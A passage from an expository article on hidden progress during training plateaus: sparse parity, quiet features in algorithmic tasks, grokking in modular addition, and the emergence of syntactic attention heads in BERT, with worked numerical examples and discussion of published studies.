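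With k = 3 and all weights starting at 1, a hidden weight v grows at the rate v². The solution is v = 1/(1 − s), where s is the share of the time until the weights grow without limit. For an input of 3,000 coordinates, the accuracy formula gives approximately:

| Share of time elapsed | Hidden weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 50.006% |
| 90% | 10 | 50.8% |
| 95% | 20 | 55% |
| 98% | 50 | 85% |
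| 99% | 100 | 99.8% |

Halfway through the plateau, the hidden weights have doubled, but detecting the gain in accuracy would take about 240 million test examples. The network is therefore making progress that no ordinary test would detect.

But the hidden weight doesn't rise at an even pace either. If the run stops when the weight reaches 100, the weight's transition width is about 8% of the run, compared with about 4% for accuracy and about 62% for the weight's logarithm. Whether this progress counts as gradual therefore depends on the scale, as it does for output scores. The percentages don't carry over to real networks, which differ from this model, but "continual progress" in the weights doesn't necessarily mean steady progress.

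### What Barak and colleagues call a progress measure

In their experiments, Barak and colleagues tracked the weights on the hidden coordinates directly. They also plotted a measure that doesn't require knowing which coordinates are hidden, the largest change in any weight since the start:

ρ(t) = maxᵢ |wᵢ(t) − wᵢ(0)|

This quantity rose during the plateau, and its curve differed clearly when the network trained on pure noise. The loss began to fall only once the hidden weights were larger than all the others.

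They define a progress measure as any function of the state of training that helps predict the remaining time to convergence, which means the measure and the remaining time must be statistically dependent. By this definition, only a memoryless process has no progress measures.

The definition is deliberately weak, and Barak and colleagues acknowledge that trivial measures satisfy it. For example, if a program tries every possible set in alphabetical order, the number of sets it has tried predicts how long it still needs, even though it isn't building up a partial solution. They therefore use their measures to argue against memoryless search and to explore ways of quantifying progress, not as proof of the Fourier-gap mechanism.

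In a later experiment, little of this progress was visible in the network's answers. Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, trained a network with 50,000 hidden units on a puzzle with 100 coordinates, six of them hidden. Its accuracy rose between about 9.7 million and 10.8 million steps. Its predictions correlated strongly with the individual hidden coordinates only during that rise.

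They then trained networks with only 100 hidden units to imitate a checkpoint of the large one for a million steps, and after that to imitate the finished version. A checkpoint from the middle of the climb enabled the small network to reach 100% accuracy, but checkpoints from the beginning or end did not. At step 9.7 million, the large network's predicted labels didn't yet pass on enough of whatever had built up in its weights to help the small network.

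### Intermediate results in other algorithms

Sparse parity has only one step to learn, apart from finding the coordinates. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (Naidu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for hidden progress on ten tasks with well-known step-by-step solutions. The tasks included binary addition and multiplication, finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, and breadth-first search, which visits the points of a network in order of their distance from a starting point.

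They trained 18,544 transformers and compared the best loss at each computing budget. On six of the tasks, the loss stayed flat or fell slowly as the budget grew, and then fell rapidly. Similar drops in loss occurred within single training runs, so pass/fail scoring didn't cause them.

Naidu and colleagues used linear probes to see what the networks represented during the plateau. A linear probe is a simple formula fitted to estimate a variable, such as the carry in an addition, from a network's internal activity. They fitted each probe on 10,000 examples, tested it on 1,000 others and compared the result with that of probes on untrained networks. Several variables, which they call quiet features, became readable before the loss fell. These included the carry in addition and the queue of points waiting for a visit in breadth-first search.

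Binary addition shows how a network can learn a useful feature without its predictions improving. Except for the final carry, each digit of the sum is the parity of the two input digits and the carry, meaning it is 1 if an odd number of those three bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. A network that represents the carry perfectly but doesn't yet combine it with both input digits can't predict these digits of the sum any better than before.

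Naidu and colleagues say that the features appear well before the loss drops, but they show this lead in graphs without giving a number of steps. Some of the graphs compare separate runs trained with different amounts of compute. These show that networks trained too briefly to solve the task already represent the carry, but not how long a single network represents it before the loss falls. The graphs of single runs do show that timing, and in them the features generally appeared first at early positions in the sequence.

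They also checked whether the networks use the features. If a probe computes w·x + b from the internal activity x, the smallest change that leaves the probe with no information is

x* = x − [(w·x + b) / ‖w‖²] × w

They replaced x with x* and compared the damage with that from removing a random direction. In the 2026 version of the paper, Naidu and colleagues report these effects on accuracy, among others:

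| Task | Feature removed | Extra change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | −41.2 points |
| Addition, 64 bits | Carry | −75.1 points |
| Addition, 16 bits | Digit of the first number | 0.0 points |
| Addition, 32 bits | Digit of the first number | −92.7 points |
| Breadth-first search | Queue | −43.6 points |
| Largest sum in a list | Whether the previous number is negative | −4.1 points |

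The results for the carry and the queue are strong evidence that working networks rely on these variables. The zero for 16-bit addition is a warning that a probe can read information the network doesn't use in that form. Many probes also became less accurate after the loss fell, so the finished network may represent some of these variables differently than it did on the plateau.

In *Marginals Before Conditionals*, Sahasrabudhe (2026) measured how long before the drop in loss progress could be detected. A small transformer received a string with K possible answers, followed by a selector that determined the correct one. The network first learned to spread its probability evenly over the K candidates, and its loss stayed at log K for thousands of steps. To detect early use of the selector, Sahasrabudhe shuffled the selectors between examples and measured how much the loss rose. Shuffling had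 a clear effect before the main drop, with an average lead of 52% of the total waiting time. With K = 20, the effect appeared at about step 2,750, and the loss dropped at about step 8,700.

During this plateau, successive movements of the weights pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation). Sahasrabudhe describes this as a random walk. However, if the 0.04 comes from a small constant drift, the drift would outweigh the accumulated noise after about 25 movements, so the low similarity is also compatible with slow, consistent progress. Comparing the weights' straight-line distance from where they began the plateau with the distance expected from noise alone would help distinguish a random walk from steady drift.

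### When a progress measure is informative

A smooth hidden quantity is weak evidence that a network is making progress during a plateau. The weights move in small steps, so every run has many quantities that change smoothly. One is the number of steps completed, which also rises in a run that never learns anything.

Distance to the final weights is a more tempting example. Suppose the weights take a pure random walk. Halfway through, they are typically 71% as far from their end point as they were at the start, and after 90% of the run they are 32% as far. The curve looks like steady progress towards a goal, but the end point is just where the walk stopped. Researchers also can't compute this measure until the run is over. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) acknowledges that its own measures are retrospective in this way, and warns that a measure changing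 at the same time as the loss is not evidence of a mechanism.

A progress measure is informative if it meets three conditions:

- It predicts when the score will rise in new runs.
- The later behaviour depends on the thing it measures.
- The researcher had a reason to choose it other than its smooth curve.

To test whether a measure predicts when a network will learn, a researcher could train 40 networks from different starting weights and compare them at step 5,000, while all are still at chance. The researcher would use half the runs to fit a rule relating the measure to the remaining time, then test the rule unchanged on the other half. Comparing runs at the same step ensures that the rule can't rely on the step count. The test should also include runs that never learn, because a measure that rises equally in those doesn't predict whether a network will learn.

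A useful forecast would have to meet a higher standard than a correlation. Sparse parity should be easier to forecast than most cases, since the starting weights largely determine the waiting time, but Barak and colleagues' plots of ρ don't measure how accurate such predictions would be. Sahasrabudhe's average lead gives only a rough rule, that the loss will drop at about 2.1 times the step at which the precursor appears. In the example above, the rule predicts a drop at step 5,700, which is 3,000 steps too early. Most of those results also come from one random seed per condition.

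Testing whether the later drop in loss depends on progress during the plateau requires an intervention, preferably during training. Gopalani and Hu trained a transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list, using clock arithmetic. For each output, the attention layer has to learn which two inputs to use. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell, but the share of attention on the right inputs rose noticeably. The plateau became shorter when they multiplied the attention on those inputs by 10, and longer when they multiplied it by 0.5 or 0.2.

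To check whether any head start would speed up training, Gopalani and Hu copied parts of a trained network into new ones. Copying the attention weights, together with the embeddings that feed them, largely removed the plateau, but copying the other components did not. This is much better evidence that the drop in loss depends on those parts than a curve that rises during the plateau. Naidu and colleagues' ablations support a weaker conclusion, because they removed features from networks that had already learned the task. Suppressing the carry throughout training would test whether the drop in loss depends on it.

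The reason for choosing a measure matters because there are so many to choose from. Barak and colleagues derived theirs from an analysis of the gradient. Naidu and colleagues took their variables from textbook algorithms, and also reported the ones that appeared only when the loss fell. Knowing the finished algorithm also helps, as it did for modular addition. A researcher who instead tracks 500 quantities and keeps the one that rises most smoothly before the jump needs to test that same quantity on new runs.

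## Compare internal and external timing: grokking in modular addition

If a structure grew inside the network during the plateau, the next step is to compare when it formed with when the score rose. A structure that was mostly complete thousands of steps before the rise needs a different explanation from one that appeared at the same time. The most detailed comparison comes from modular addition, where researchers know the finished network's algorithm well enough to measure how much of it is present at any checkpoint.

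### The gap between fitting and generalising

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of the table for an arithmetic operation and tested them on the missing entries. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4.

The best-known run in "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" trained a network on division modulo 97, with half of the division table as training data and no weight decay. The network got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps but needed close to a million steps to do as well on the test examples. Test accuracy had barely moved by step 100,000, so the rise may have taken most of the run, although it looks sudden on the paper's logarithmic axis.

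The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. In a similar task with permutations of five objects, where the network trained on 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the training data increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. Of the changes tested, weight decay helped most, more than halving the data needed compared with most of the others.

Nanda and colleagues trained a network on addition modulo 113 for 40,000 steps with strong weight decay. Every step used all of the roughly 3,830 training sums, so one step is also one pass through the data. Test accuracy rose only at about step 10,000, long after the network had fitted the training sums.

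### How the trained network adds

The finished network treats numbers as positions on a circle, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The calculation has three steps:

1. The first layer turns the inputs a and b into the waves cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The middle layers multiply these waves and combine the products, using the school identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
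3. For each possible answer c, the output layers compute cos(w(a+b−c)) in the same way. This is 1 if c is the right answer and smaller otherwise.

One frequency isn't enough to separate the right answer clearly from all the wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right one. With k = 35, that answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves rules it out. The network in the main experiment used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies.

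The evidence for this algorithm is strong. A weighted sum of the five waves accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits, and when Nanda and colleagues removed everything else from the logits, the loss fell by 70%. When they removed the signals at the five key frequencies just before the output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Four networks trained from other random starts learned the same algorithm with different frequencies.

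### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues used the key frequencies to build two progress measures. For both, they first wrote the logits for all 12,769 sums as a combination of waves in a and b.

Restricted loss is the model's loss when everything is removed except a constant and the waves for a + b at the key frequencies. It falls as the general circuit gets better at solving the task by itself.

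Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums after removing only the five key frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five should affect them little. Excluded loss therefore rises when the network starts to rely on the general circuit even for sums it has memorised.

| Phase | Steps | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | falls | high |
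| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to fall | rises | flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

Test accuracy jumped during cleanup, after the general circuit had largely formed. During circuit formation, test accuracy and training loss were both flat, so neither showed that the network was replacing one way of answering the training sums with another. Nanda and colleagues also found that deleting everything except the key frequencies improved checkpoints' performance on the task. The network could already partly generalise, but something else in it was making its answers worse.

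Restricted loss was still falling when cleanup began, so the circuit was not quite finished. In the four other runs, memorisation also ended at about step 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

Both measures need the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues read off the finished network. They also describe a version that doesn't need them, which computes the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies and takes the largest value. They report that this gives broadly similar curves.

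### How memorisation can hide a working circuit

A network that has memorised its training sums also gives confident answers to sums it hasn't seen, and nearly all of those answers are wrong. The general circuit has to outweigh these wrong answers before accuracy on unseen sums improves.

Suppose the general circuit raises the right answer's logit by an amount that grows evenly from 0 to 10 over 10,000 steps. On each test sum, the memorising part raises some wrong answer's logit by a fixed amount, and across the test sums these amounts range evenly from 7 to 9. The network answers a sum correctly once the first push exceeds the second:

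| Step | Push towards the right answer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 0% |
| 7,000 | 7 | 0% |
| 7,500 | 7.5 | 25% |
| 8,000 | 8 | 50% |
| 9,000 | 9 | 100% |

Accuracy goes from 0 to 100% in 2,000 steps, although the general circuit grows at the same rate throughout. The circuit's transition width is 8,000 steps, compared with 1,600 for accuracy.

Cleanup makes accuracy rise more steeply. If every memorising push starts to shrink at step 7,000, by 3 units per 1,000 steps, the gap closes four times as fast and accuracy reaches 100% at step 7,500. The transition width falls to 400 steps.

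This example explains the accuracy curve better than the loss curve. If the memorising pushes stayed fixed, the average test loss would start at about 8 and fall by about 1 every 1,000 steps, so a continuous metric would reveal the progress. In the real run, test loss was flat during circuit formation, so the memorising pushes probably changed during that time.

A run in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) suggests a possible reason. They trained a similar transformer on the same task and split the right answer's logit into a part from the general circuit and a remainder, which they attributed to memorisation. Training accuracy was perfect by step 200. Both parts then grew until step 1,500, by which point the general circuit's part had overtaken the other. Test loss didn't start to fall until step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step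 6,000. If the memorising part's push towards wrong answers was also growing, it could have cancelled the general circuit's early gains.

The 2,000-step lag is approximate. Varma and colleagues warn that their method tends to overestimate the general circuit and underestimate memorisation. The method also tracks only the right answer's logit, and test loss kept falling after the memorising part of that logit had reached about zero. They think the network was still removing wrong answers on the test sums then.

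### Why weight decay removes the memorising part

Weight decay penalises large weights. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights, and they argue that the general circuit is more efficient than memorisation once there is enough training data.

Suppose a training sum needs a total push of 10 towards the right answer, and each unit of push adds 3 to the weight penalty if it comes from memorisation but only 1 if it comes from the general circuit. The penalty is then 30 for memorisation alone, 20 for an even mixture and 10 for the general circuit alone. The network gives the same answers on the training data in all three cases, but training can reduce the penalty by moving from memorisation to the general circuit. This would explain why excluded loss rises while training loss stays flat.

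For generalization to be delayed, the general circuit must be slower to learn as well as more efficient. Varma and colleagues checked this with a simulation in which two ready-made circuits competed under weight decay. Grokking appeared when the general circuit was more efficient but slower to learn. Test loss fell immediately if both circuits learned at the same speed, and never fell if the general circuit was less efficient. They leave open why general circuits form more slowly in real networks.

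Memorisation has to store every new example, so the theory predicts that it should become less efficient as the training set grows, while the general circuit should stay equally efficient. Experiments confirmed both predictions by comparing networks trained on random answers, which can only memorise, with networks that relied almost entirely on the general circuit.

It follows that memorisation should be more efficient than the general solution on a small enough training set. Varma and colleagues took networks that had already learned modular addition perfectly and continued training them on a small subset of the same sums. Test accuracy collapsed to nearly zero, although the networks had seen no new data. As the theory predicted, the subset size at which this happened didn't depend on the strength of weight decay. This is good evidence for the theory, because few other explanations of grokking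 would predict it.

Near the training set size where the two methods are about equally efficient, some new networks settled at middling test accuracy. They needed about 2,000 training sums to reach 70%, while networks that had started from the full solution kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. This gap resembles hysteresis.

But weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues' best-known run didn't use it. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without some form of regularisation (a technique that discourages overfitting). Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, worked in place of weight decay at two of the three settings they tried. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent itself may weakly favour efficient circuits.

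### The lazy-to-rich account

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain the delay without weight decay. A network's features are the quantities that its inner layers compute from the input. In what theorists call lazy training, the weights move so little that the features hardly change, and the network behaves like this linear approximation around its starting weights θ(0):

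f(θ, x) ≈ f(θ(0), x) + ∇f(θ(0), x) · (θ − θ(0))

In lazy training, the network can fit its training data, but it generalises badly if its initial features don't suit the task. In rich training, the features change. Kumar and colleagues propose that a grokking network first fits the data lazily and learns useful features only later.

Their main example is a target equal to half the square of one weighted sum of the inputs. With D inputs, a network with fixed features needs on the order of D² examples, while one that learns features needs on the order of D. Ignoring constants, that is roughly 10,000 examples compared with 100 when there are 100 inputs. A network trained on 1,000 examples could therefore generalise, but only after its features had changed.

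The theory lets the experimenter control the delay by multiplying the network's output by a number α. When α is large, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data, so the features stay nearly fixed for longer. Increasing α lengthened the delay, and reducing it removed grokking. In the type of transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, changing α alone also made grokking shrink continuously and then vanish. The long delay is therefore not an inherent property of modular addition. *Position* (2025), a paper about simple models of training, even treats grokking as a special case of a badly initialised network.

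Kumar and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic with no weight decay. It grokked while the overall size of its weights increased, whereas the weights in Nanda and colleagues' run shrank. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), which later reviewed this work, calls the causal link between weight size and delayed generalisation unclear. Weight decay convincingly explains the cleanup that Nanda and colleagues observed, but grokking in general doesn't require the weights to shrink.

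### Separating the features from the final layer

Taken strictly, the lazy-to-rich account implies that the features stay almost unchanged until the jump. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, tested this by splitting the network into two parts:

f(x) = W φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the representation, the list of numbers that reaches the final layer, and W is the final layer, which turns those numbers into logits. They used four kinds of measure, none of which requires knowing the algorithm:

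- Critical dimension. Group the representations by their right answer and project them onto random directions. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of directions at which a flat boundary can still separate two groups half the time. Lower values mean better-organised representations.
- The geometry of the groups, including how far each one spreads and how similarly different groups are oriented.
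- Probe accuracy. Freeze the representation, train a new final layer with strong weight decay and compare its accuracy with the network's own. If the new layer does much better, the existing one is using the representation badly.
- Kernel alignment. This measures how closely similarity between representations matches having the same answer. High alignment means that a new final layer would learn quickly.

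They applied these to modular addition, to the composition of permutations of five objects, and to sparse parity with 40 bits, three of which determined the answer. For each task they trained a transformer and a simpler network without attention.

Critical dimension fell gradually throughout training. On training examples, 20% to 80% of its total fall came before test accuracy began to rise, depending on the task and network. On test examples, 5% to 50% did. Kernel alignment was much higher on training examples than on test examples, and this gap was typically largest after the network had fitted its training data but before test accuracy began to rise. Chou and colleagues conclude that the representation improves slowly throughout training, while the final layer adapts quickly to the training data and gets ahead of the representation.

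The test figures matter more for this argument, because a network can separate its training examples by memorising them. The largest fall before the jump, 50%, clearly contradicts the claim that the representation stays fixed, but the smallest, 5%, is not far from what the strict lazy-to-rich account predicts.

These shares also don't measure how fast the representation changed. If 30% of the fall came in the first 8,000 steps and 70% in the next 1,000, the representation would change before the jump, but it would change about 19 times as fast during the jump. The average for the sparse-parity transformer is weaker than the others because that model grokked in only one of its three runs.

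The two accounts are more similar than the paper's framing suggests. Kumar and colleagues describe early training as approximately lazy, which allows for slow change. For five of the six combinations of task and network, Chou and colleagues removed grokking partly by shrinking the scale of the final layer, much as recommended in the earlier theory. They usually increased the training data as well, so we can't tell from these controls which change mattered. At least for several of these tasks, though, the controls do rule out the idea that nothing useful happens to the representation before the jump.

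### A delayed rise caused by the training recipe

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, showed that grokking can also occur in tasks with images, text and molecules. One of their examples used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Chou and colleagues repeated this example with initial weights six times their normal size and only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. Test accuracy rose late and ended at about 80%.

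In this run the representation got worse before the rise, with probe accuracy falling and critical dimension increasing. The network's own final layer also overfitted much more than the probe did. With normal initial weights and 10,000 images, the delay and these problems disappeared. Chou and colleagues therefore call the grokking spurious, an artefact of an unusual training setup that damaged the representation.

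The measurements support this diagnosis, but the control changed both the weights and the amount of data, so either change could be responsible. Chou and colleagues also point out that a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, reaches nearly 98% on MNIST, but the comparison is fair only if that classifier trained on the same 1,000 images. Test accuracy did rise late in this run, whatever the cause. "Spurious" here means that the network was recovering from a bad start, so the curve is a poor guide to how networks normally learn digits.

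### Whether the cleanup is abrupt

Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is gradual, but their evidence supports this better for the growth of the general circuit than for the removal of memorisation, which they call cleanup. During cleanup, the sum of squared weights dropped sharply, and the weights became concentrated on a few frequencies much faster than before. Both changes were measured inside the network, so a pass/fail score can't have produced them.

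The training settings give a rough estimate of how long cleanup should take. With a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1, the optimiser multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each step, in addition to applying the gradient update. If no gradient counteracts this decay, a weight halves in about 690 steps and loses 99% of its size in about 4,600. Weight decay alone would therefore produce a cleanup lasting about a few thousand steps.

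The output can change faster than the weights. If a memorised answer depends on the product of weights in three layers, and all three halve, its contribution to the output falls to an eighth. That contribution shrinks by 90% in about 770 steps, while each weight takes 2,300 steps to shrink by the same proportion. Steady decay in the weights could therefore be enough to cause a fairly abrupt change in the answers.

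Restarting from the checkpoint at step 9,400 with a tenth of the weight decay would test this. If passive decay determines how fast cleanup happens, cleanup should take about ten times as long. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) notes that the transition tends to come later and be less sharp without weight decay, which fits this explanation but doesn't isolate the cleanup phase.

### Whether each frequency forms separately

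Restricted loss combines all the key frequencies, so it can hide quick changes just as an average over examples can. Suppose the five frequencies each take 400 steps to form, starting at steps 2,000, 3,500, 5,000, 6,500 and 8,000, and each contributes a fifth of the circuit's strength. The total then has a transition width of 6,000 steps, although each frequency's is only 320.

Nanda and colleagues plotted the five frequencies separately for their main run. They describe smooth growth in each one, with bends at the boundaries between phases, but don't report transition widths. Someone with the checkpoints could measure the width for each frequency and compare it with the width of the total. Measuring all 56 frequencies, rather than only the final five, would also catch any that grew and then disappeared.

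Some of Varma and colleagues' runs suggest that a network can learn a general solution in stages. They trained one network on 1,532 sums, close to the size where memorisation and the general circuit are about equally efficient. Its test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million passes through the data, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100% as the size of the weights dropped suddenly. They suspect that the network had found a second, more efficient version of the general circuit. They picked this run because it showed the pattern clearly, and training sets this close to the point of equal efficiency are unusual, so the run doesn't show that such steps are common.

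### Repeated data and language models

Grokking needs a training set small enough to memorise. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on 60% or more of the addition table generalised immediately, while those trained on 10% or 20% had not generalised after 40,000 steps. A language model trained on each passage only once has much less opportunity to memorise answers that mask a general circuit.

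Varma and colleagues expect their ideas about efficiency and speed of learning to apply to larger models, but not necessarily the sharp transition. Modular addition has only two kinds of solution, one that is inefficient but learned quickly and another that is efficient but learned slowly. Language modelling uses many circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, which probably vary widely in both efficiency and speed of learning.

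Removing repetition doesn't remove every jump, however. Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer to add five-digit numbers, drawing new numbers at every step so that it almost never saw the same sum twice. Training and test loss fell together, so there was no grokking, but they still fell in steep stages as the network learned individual digits of the answer. One stage didn't show in the average loss because it overlapped with the end of another. When they limited the same task to 700 examples, the gap between training and test loss came back, along with a sharp late drop.

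Comparing training loss with loss on unseen data is therefore a useful first test for any new curve. If the two fall together, memorisation is probably not masking a finished circuit, and the jump probably has another cause. If a large gap closes during the jump, masking is plausible, but the MNIST run shows that a damaged representation can produce the same pattern.

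## Change the suspected structure and retrain: grammar in BERT

In modular addition, the general circuit grew for thousands of steps before test accuracy rose. Chen and colleagues studied a case in which the internal structure itself appeared abruptly, shortly before grammatical ability rose. That order alone doesn't show that the structure produced the ability, because a third change could have caused both. They therefore retrained the network from scratch with an extra loss term that suppressed or encouraged the structure.

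### Attention heads that follow grammar

BERT trains by masked language modelling. The training program hides 15% of the tokens in a text, and the network predicts them from the words on both sides. Chen and colleagues trained the standard version, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, on books and English Wikipedia.

For each word in a text, an attention head gives every word a raw score, and a formula called the softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. The head then collects information from each word in proportion to its weight.

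Grammarians can describe a sentence as a set of links between each word and the word it depends on, its parent. In "She bought a red car", the parent of "red" is "car", and the parent of "car" is "bought". Some heads in a trained BERT specialise in one type of link, such as adjective to noun. Chen and colleagues call this pattern syntactic attention structure and measure it with the unlabelled attachment score (UAS):

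1. For each word and each head, take the other word with the largest attention weight, in either direction, as the head's guess at the parent.
2. For each type of grammatical link, choose the head that guesses best.
3. Calculate the share of all links that the chosen heads get right.

They calculated UAS on 1,000 newspaper documents with grammatical labels. A head that always attends to the next word will find the parent of many articles and adjectives, so a model can get a low or middling score without having learned any grammar, and a sudden rise in the score is more informative than its level.

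They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. One pair contrasts "These patients do respect themselves" with the same sentence ending in "himself". To score a sentence, they hid each token in turn and added up the log-probabilities the network gave the hidden tokens. The network is right about a pair if the grammatical sentence gets the higher total, so random guessing scores about 50%.

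### Which came first

The loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000. UAS shot up at the start of this fall, then levelled off while the loss kept falling. BLiMP accuracy began its own sharp rise during the later part of the fall. All three training runs showed this order. However, scores on most tasks in GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests that require some further training, jumped together with UAS, so some useful behaviour changed at the same time as the structure.

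A public collection of 25 other BERT runs can't confirm the order. Only five of them have intermediate checkpoints, and in those, both UAS and BLiMP had already risen by step 20,000.

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, looked for the same sequence in models that predict the next word. In the Pythia models, UAS rose at about 512 million training tokens, and BLiMP accuracy jumped immediately afterwards. In a small GPT-2, BLiMP accuracy climbed from about 4 million tokens, paused at 32 to 64 million, when the attention structure formed, and then climbed again. At least in that model, a good deal of grammatical ability came before the structure.

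### Two checks for artefacts

UAS and BLiMP accuracy are both thresholded metrics, so Chen and colleagues replaced UAS with the attention weight on the grammatically linked word, and BLiMP accuracy with the probability of the grammatical sentence relative to its partner. Both of these continuous metrics still jumped.

They also checked whether the weights had just started changing faster. The learning rate can't explain the jump, because warmup ended at step 10,000 and the rate then fell only from about 99% to 98% of its maximum during the drop in loss. The jump also appeared when they replotted the run against the overall size of the weights, the weights' distance from their starting values, and the length of the path the weights had travelled.

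The path length is only approximate, because they measured it between checkpoints instead of at every step. But all three axes agree, so a mere change of speed is unlikely.

Neither check rules out the possibility that a poor choice of training settings caused the jump. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it might vanish with a different architecture or optimiser. *Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) tested one setting, the learning rate, in a four-layer BERT, using values from half to four times the original. The attention structure emerged at every rate, though there were only two runs for each.

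In their main experiment, they instead varied the amount of text by training networks on fixed sets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences, each reused many times. The structure emerged sharply once the set was large enough, while networks with small sets overfitted early and never showed the drop in loss that accompanies it. A long run is therefore not enough without varied text.

### Adding a penalty to the loss

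To control the structure, Chen and colleagues trained BERT on this loss:

L = L(masked words) + λ × Σ γ(i, j)

The sum runs over all pairs of words i and j that a parsing program had labelled as grammatically linked in the training text. γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight from i to j in any head, plus the largest from j to i. A positive λ penalises attention between linked words and so suppresses the structure, while a negative λ promotes it. For temporary suppression, λ was 0.001 at first and was later set to zero.

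The table gives averages over three runs of each kind:

| Training | Loss, step 100,000 | BLiMP, step 100,000 | Loss, step 300,000 | BLiMP, step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Permanent suppression removed the jumps in UAS and BLiMP accuracy. It lowered BLiMP accuracy by 7 points at step 100,000 and by 13 points at step 300,000. With so few runs, both gaps are slightly less than two standard errors, so their exact size is uncertain.

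Promoting the structure made it appear earlier and improved the loss at first, but the final loss was much worse than in normal training. Grammatical ability was about the same, so extra attention to grammatical links doesn't improve it.

Suppressing the structure for only 3,000 steps made it appear sooner afterwards, with a larger jump in UAS. The loss was slightly better than normal at step 100,000, but this advantage was gone by step 300,000. Longer suppression delayed the jump and made it smaller, until there was no clear jump.

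The turning point was at about step 6,000, when the loss of the suppressed networks had its own early drop. Chen and colleagues think these networks were learning an alternative strategy that relies on more distant words. In tests on short extracts, the suppressed networks' predictions improved first on the longest extracts and later on shorter ones. Networks released from the penalty during this early drop did worse on every measure than those released before or after it.

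Counting steps overstates how much training happened early on, because the learning rate was still rising towards its maximum. The first 3,000 steps amount to only about 450 steps at the full rate, and the first 6,000 to about 1,800. Suppression for the equivalent of a few hundred full-rate steps helped, and suppression for a few thousand could prevent the jump altogether.

### What the grammar score depends on

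Suppressing a structure during training directly tests whether its formation caused an ability to develop. As Barez and colleagues point out, disabling the structure in a finished network can't show this.

The best evidence is that the two jumps moved together. When Chen and colleagues shifted the jump in UAS by varying how long they suppressed the structure, the jump in grammar still came after it. If the two jumps had coincided by chance, delaying the jump in UAS should not have delayed the jump in grammar.

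Aoyama and Wilcox applied the same kind of penalty to two-layer GPT-2 models, varying its strength λ. Without a penalty, UAS rose abruptly between 16 and 64 million tokens. With λ = 0.001, it rose briefly and then fell towards zero, and with λ = 0.01 it hardly rose at all. From then on, BLiMP accuracy was highest without a penalty and lowest with λ = 0.01. This makes it much less likely that the BERT result, which came from three runs, was due to chance.

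Chen and colleagues call the structure necessary for complex grammar, which is too strong if it means that grammar is impossible without it. At step 100,000 the suppressed networks scored 67%, which is 17 points above chance, compared with 24 for the normal network. They later scored 62%, still well above the 50% expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues accept that a network eventually develops other ways to represent some grammatical abilities.

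They also found that across the 25 public BERT runs, networks with higher UAS did not have better BLiMP scores. Grammar could still depend on the structure, since we would expect this result if a network needs only a certain amount of structure and all 25 had enough. In the promoted networks, grammar started to improve before UAS had finished rising, which supports this reading.

### Finished networks may use different heads

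Experiments on finished networks suggest that grammar depends less on such heads. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, took four heads in GPT-2 that normally attend from a verb to its subject. In sentences such as "The flower by the bed is…", they forced these heads to attend only to the wrong noun, "bed". They then scored whether the network continued the sentence as if the subject were the flower (1) or the bed (0). The average score fell only from 0.94 to 0.72. Changing four random heads had a clearly smaller effect on only one of their two measures.

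Timkey and Linzen suggest that other parts of the network carry the same information, or that these heads mattered more earlier in training. They couldn't test the second idea, because GPT-2 has no public intermediate checkpoints.

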